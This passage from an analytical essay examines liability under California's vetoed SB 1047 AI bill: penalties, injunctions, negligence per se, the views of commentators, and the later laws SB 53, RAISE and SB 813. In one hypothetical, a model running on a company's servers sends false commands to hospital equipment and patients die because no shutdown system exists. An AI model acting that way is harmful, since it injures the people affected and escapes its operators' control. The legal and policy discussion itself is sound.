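The bill did not explain how to count violations. It capped total penalties for "related violations" at $10 million for auditors and the operators of computing clusters. It had no such cap for developers, which suggests that a developer could have faced several penalties for one release.

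A better chance of proving the case could cost the developer more than either figure. Say that victims with $600 million of property damage would have a 40 percent chance of winning under existing law, because they know little about what the company did. Say that the bill's published documents raise this to 60 percent. The developer's expected payment rises by

(60% − 40%) × $600 million = $120 million

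These percentages are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the effect, but they illustrate why a company might worry more about the records it had to create than about the penalty.

### A breach that hurts nobody

Suppose the same developer skips a test its protocol requires and releases the model, and a month later an employee reports this to the Attorney General. The model has caused no harm, and when the company runs the test, it finds nothing alarming.

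Under negligence law, nobody would have had a claim against the company. Under the early-summer drafts, it could have owed a penalty of up to $20 million. The official summary of an earlier draft in LegiPlex describes a civil penalty for "a violation of these provisions" and does not mention a harm requirement. Under the final text, the company would have owed no penalty, because its breach had neither hurt anyone nor put the public in imminent danger.

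The result would have been different if the late test had shown that the model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent and the company had kept selling access. The state could then have argued that the breach was an imminent threat to public safety, and the $20 million cap would have applied again. The bill did not define "imminent". A company could have replied that a threat is not imminent until somebody is trying to make the nerve agent, by which time a penalty would be of little use.

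The Attorney General could have asked for a court order in either case. Calvin described the bar for an order as "high but reachable", because California courts normally grant injunctions only against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury. The bar might have been lower for the state than he suggested. In a 1983 case about a waste disposal site, the California Supreme Court held that if a public body seeks a preliminary injunction under a law that expressly provides for injunctions, and will probably win the case, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

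A developer could have rebutted that presumption by showing that an order would do it grave harm. This would have been easy to show if the order took its main product off the market. The judge would then have weighed the harm to each side. An order to run the missing test within two weeks would have been much easier to get than an order to withdraw the model.

The August amendments also removed the explicit mention of shutdown and deletion as remedies. A judge could still have ordered either under the clause allowing "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", but would have had less reason to think legislators expected such an order. For a developer that broke a rule without causing harm, the amendments replaced a possible $20 million penalty with a possible order to correct the violation.

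### Help for victims who sue

SB 1047 gave victims no new claim, but section 22608 preserved their existing rights and remedies and made the bill's duties "cumulative" with those under other laws. The bill would have helped victims mainly by giving them access to documents. Before filing a lawsuit, someone injured in an attack on a chlorine plant could have read the developer's protocol, compared it with those of other companies and checked the audit report for breaches. This would have made it much easier to persuade a judge not to dismiss the case at the start.

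Once the case began, she could have demanded the test records, which the company had to keep in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The duty to take reasonable care to make harms traceable might have helped her show which model the attacker had used. Redactions would have limited what she could learn at first, and the full protocol was exempt from public records requests, but neither would have stopped a court from ordering the company to hand it over.

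A proven breach might have helped her as well. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a rule that lawyers call negligence per se, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the plaintiff establishes four things:

1. the defendant broke a statute or regulation;
2. the breach caused a death, an injury or damage to property;
3. the accident was of the kind that the law was meant to prevent;
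4. the plaintiff was one of the people whom the law was meant to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

Nothing in SB 1047 barred people from using its provisions as the basis for a private suit under another law. California legislators know how to write such a bar, since the state's consumer privacy act contains one. SB 1047 instead preserved existing remedies, which suggests that it left such suits available.

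The presumption's usefulness would have depended on which duty the developer broke. Suppose a model running on a company's own servers starts sending false commands to hospital equipment. The company takes nine hours to stop it because it never built the shutdown system the bill required, and 40 patients die in the eighth hour. Their families could show a clear breach that led to the deaths, and the company would have had to explain why a reasonable developer might have lacked such a system.

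A missed audit would have helped the families much less, because they would have had to show that the auditor would have found the problem and that the company would have fixed it. The presumption would also have added almost nothing to a breach of the duty to take reasonable care, because the families would first have had to prove that the company was careless, which the presumption was supposed to spare them from proving.

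The ban on risky releases did not mention care, so a victim could have argued that the model posed an unreasonable risk when it was released and that the court should therefore presume negligence. But the company could have rebutted the presumption by showing that it had tested the model sensibly and that the danger was hidden. Even the harshest reading of the ban, then, would not have turned a private negligence suit into a strict liability suit.

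Section 669 covers only death, injury and damage to property, so it would not have helped businesses that had only lost trade. Such businesses might have turned to the Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who have lost money or property sue over business practices that break other laws, even laws that give them no right to sue. Courts in those suits cannot award damages, but they can order a company to stop the practice or to return money it took from the plaintiff, so a customer might have got a subscription fee back. Local prosecutors can also seek $2,500 penalties under that law, so the Attorney General might not have been the only public official able to act on a breach.

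### The case that the bill mostly codified existing law

Calvin presented reasonable care as the usual standard of tort law. Brookings went further and wrote that the bill "largely clarifies what reasonable care means for frontier development". Mowshowitz made the best argument for this view by posing a dilemma for the bill's opponents. If a developer's plans fall short of reasonable care, the developer could already lose everything in court after a disaster, so the bill is not what makes its business unlawful. If the plans meet that standard, the bill's duty of care does not affect the business.

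This is a good reply to people who thought that a duty of reasonable care would destroy an industry, but it does not show that the bill changed little. A driver who does 80 in a 65 mph zone breaks the law with or without a camera, but a new camera will still change how he drives. If the camera sometimes gets the speed wrong, careful drivers may worry about it too. A careful developer might likewise have faced an investigation or settled a weak case, which the dilemma leaves out.

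Mowshowitz accepted much of this. He listed several differences between the bill and the common law, including the weight that courts would give to safety protocols, the public documents that would help both plaintiffs and responsible companies, and the Attorney General's power to sue. He also credited Ramakrishnan with the point that tort law exists to deter carelessness, so writing a duty down can be useful even if the duty is old. That is a reason to support the bill only if it has an effect that the old law lacked.

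Brookings' claim has a similar limit. It is about right for the duty of care, but Brookings also listed annual audits, publication and a shutdown capability, none of which tort law spelled out for developers.

### The case for substantial new exposure

Since Ball accepted that tort liability already applied to AI, his side's strongest argument is about who would enforce it and how. Existing law left enforcement mostly to victims, who would have struggled to prove a breach. Under the bill, a state office with experienced lawyers could have sued at once, using documents the developer had to write. Companies respond to the lawsuits they expect as well as the duties they owe, so this could have been a large change even if the standard of care had stayed the same.

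The California Chamber of Commerce complained in 2025 of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". That is wrong about the duties that required only reasonable care, because culpability in negligence law means failing to take reasonable care. It is closer to the truth for deadlines and other fixed requirements, which a company could violate without being careless. Even then, the state could collect a penalty only if there was harm or an imminent risk.

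The Chamber also wrote that it supported punishing bad actors, "which existing law already does". This was a reason to think the bill unnecessary, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that liability for harm would be a disaster for developers. If the law already made careless developers pay, much of the liability the Chamber feared predated the bill. The Chamber would presumably answer that the bad actor is the person who misuses the model. But California law can also hold a careless company responsible for misuse it should have foreseen, as it did with the radio station in *Weirum*.

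Kyla Christoffersen Powell, president of the Civil Justice Association of California, opposed the bill in her Capitol Weekly article *SB 1047: 'safe & secure' really means 'see you in court'* (2024). Her group is backed by businesses and campaigns for limits on lawsuits. She predicted that the bill would make AI "the next frontier in litigation", citing large penalties for mistakes during development, jury instructions that would help lawyers sue, and a power to order the destruction of models, including ones that might save lives in medicine.

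The article appeared on 16 August, a day after the date on the sponsors' summary of the amendments. Her examples fit the July text, but the final text had no jury instructions, no penalties for most harmless mistakes and no express reference to deleting models. Her main prediction holds up better. A law that let the state seek damages and legal fees and created a public record of each company's safety work would probably have led to more lawsuits after an accident. Whether that is a fault depends on how many of those lawsuits would have been justified.

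### The case that the bill created too little liability

Weil, whose commentary the Institute for Law and AI republished, wanted strict liability so that developers would ask what would make a model safe, not just what would satisfy the Attorney General. He criticized the spring draft as too weak, and that criticism applies even more to the final text, which had a lower standard and fewer penalties.

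Weil also criticized the bill for basing penalties on what a developer had spent on training rather than on the danger the model posed to the public. Under the final text, a company that spent $1 billion training a fairly harmless chatbot could owe $100 million for a first violation, while one that spent $110 million on a model with dangerous skills in virology could owe only $11 million.

His remedy for disasters too large for any company to pay for was punitive damages after smaller accidents. Suppose that a model causes $10 million of harm, and the evidence shows that the same flaw had a 1 percent chance of causing a $50 billion catastrophe. The developer and its insurers could pay at most $5 billion. The part of the expected loss that nobody would have paid is

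1% × ($50 billion − $5 billion) = $450 million

If a court added that sum to the $10 million, the developer would face the full cost of the risk it ran, even though the catastrophe did not happen.

The spring draft already allowed punitive damages, and Weil wanted it to state that courts should base them on risks of this kind. The final text instead tied them to section 3294 of the Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A company that had made an honest mistake would have paid none. Punitive damages of $450 million would also be constitutionally doubtful, because the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and this would be 45 times.

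He also proposed compulsory insurance, with the required coverage rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. Victims could then claim more money, and a reckless company would have to convince an insurer before releasing its model. SB 1047 never included this requirement, and insurers would have found the risk hard to price because testing was immature.

Weil's argument that a worthwhile technology can afford to pay for the harm it causes works only if the developer also collects a good share of the benefits. A company that gives its model away collects very little, so strict liability might stop it from releasing a model that would do the public far more good than harm. Inventors of useful products seldom capture the full value of their work, but the problem is especially severe for open models.

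### What later laws kept

California and New York have since passed narrower laws. Newsom signed California's SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 "a stricter version of the new law". The table compares SB 1047 and SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act as amended in 2026.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act as amended, in force from January 2027 |
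|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Report safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours |
| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on release at an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
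| Harm or imminent risk needed for a penalty | Yes | No | No |
| Shield against private negligence suits | No | No | No |

Both states kept the duties to publish and report and dropped those controlling what a developer could build or release. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding yearly audits to SB 53, starting in 2030 so that the new AI auditing industry would have time to grow, but the enacted law has no such requirement. The committee also stressed that the bill would have required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down, while SB 1047 would have required them to keep that ability.

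In one respect, SB 53 is harsher than the bill Newsom vetoed. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, even if no harm results. The developer that skipped a test and hurt nobody would have owed no penalty under the final text of SB 1047, but it could owe $1 million today. After the $600 million grid attack, however, the maximum penalty for one violation would be $1 million under SB 53, compared with $20 million under SB 1047.

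SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a company that commits to ten tests has more ways to break its framework than one that commits to four. This weakness was milder in SB 1047, which set out what a protocol had to cover and required reasonable care whatever the protocol said. A company therefore could not have escaped its duties by writing a protocol that promised little.

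None of these laws takes away a victim's right to sue for negligence, and AB 316 has removed one of the developers' defences. California did consider shielding developers from such suits. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, in its first version on AI, from March 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the Attorney General certify AI models. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described the effect as "civil immunity" for harm caused by a certified model. A developer could have defeated a claim by showing that it had a certificate, even if the victim proved that it was careless.

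Legislators twice weakened the protection SB 813 offered developers, as the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The first weakened version presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care but let the victim prove otherwise. The law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has no such presumption. It makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, which is nearly the wording SB 1047 used for safety protocols.

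*California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm's commentary published on Mondaq, suggests that courts may count such an audit in the developer's favour, but acknowledges that the phrase is unclear. If the auditor had warned of a flaw and the developer had ignored the warning, however, the audit would be among the victim's best evidence.

The new law does not require anyone to be audited, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability. Its companion, AB 1405, will require auditors to register with the state before they can check AI developers' compliance with California law. The two laws therefore start to build the auditing profession that SB 1047's compulsory audits would have needed.

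That may change. On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order that moved up several of the deadlines and asked for advice on stronger measures. By 16 November, state officials must report on whether to place independent auditors inside frontier AI companies, have outsiders verify the companies' safety frameworks, and require a government-verified shutdown system. SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and the ability to shut models down.
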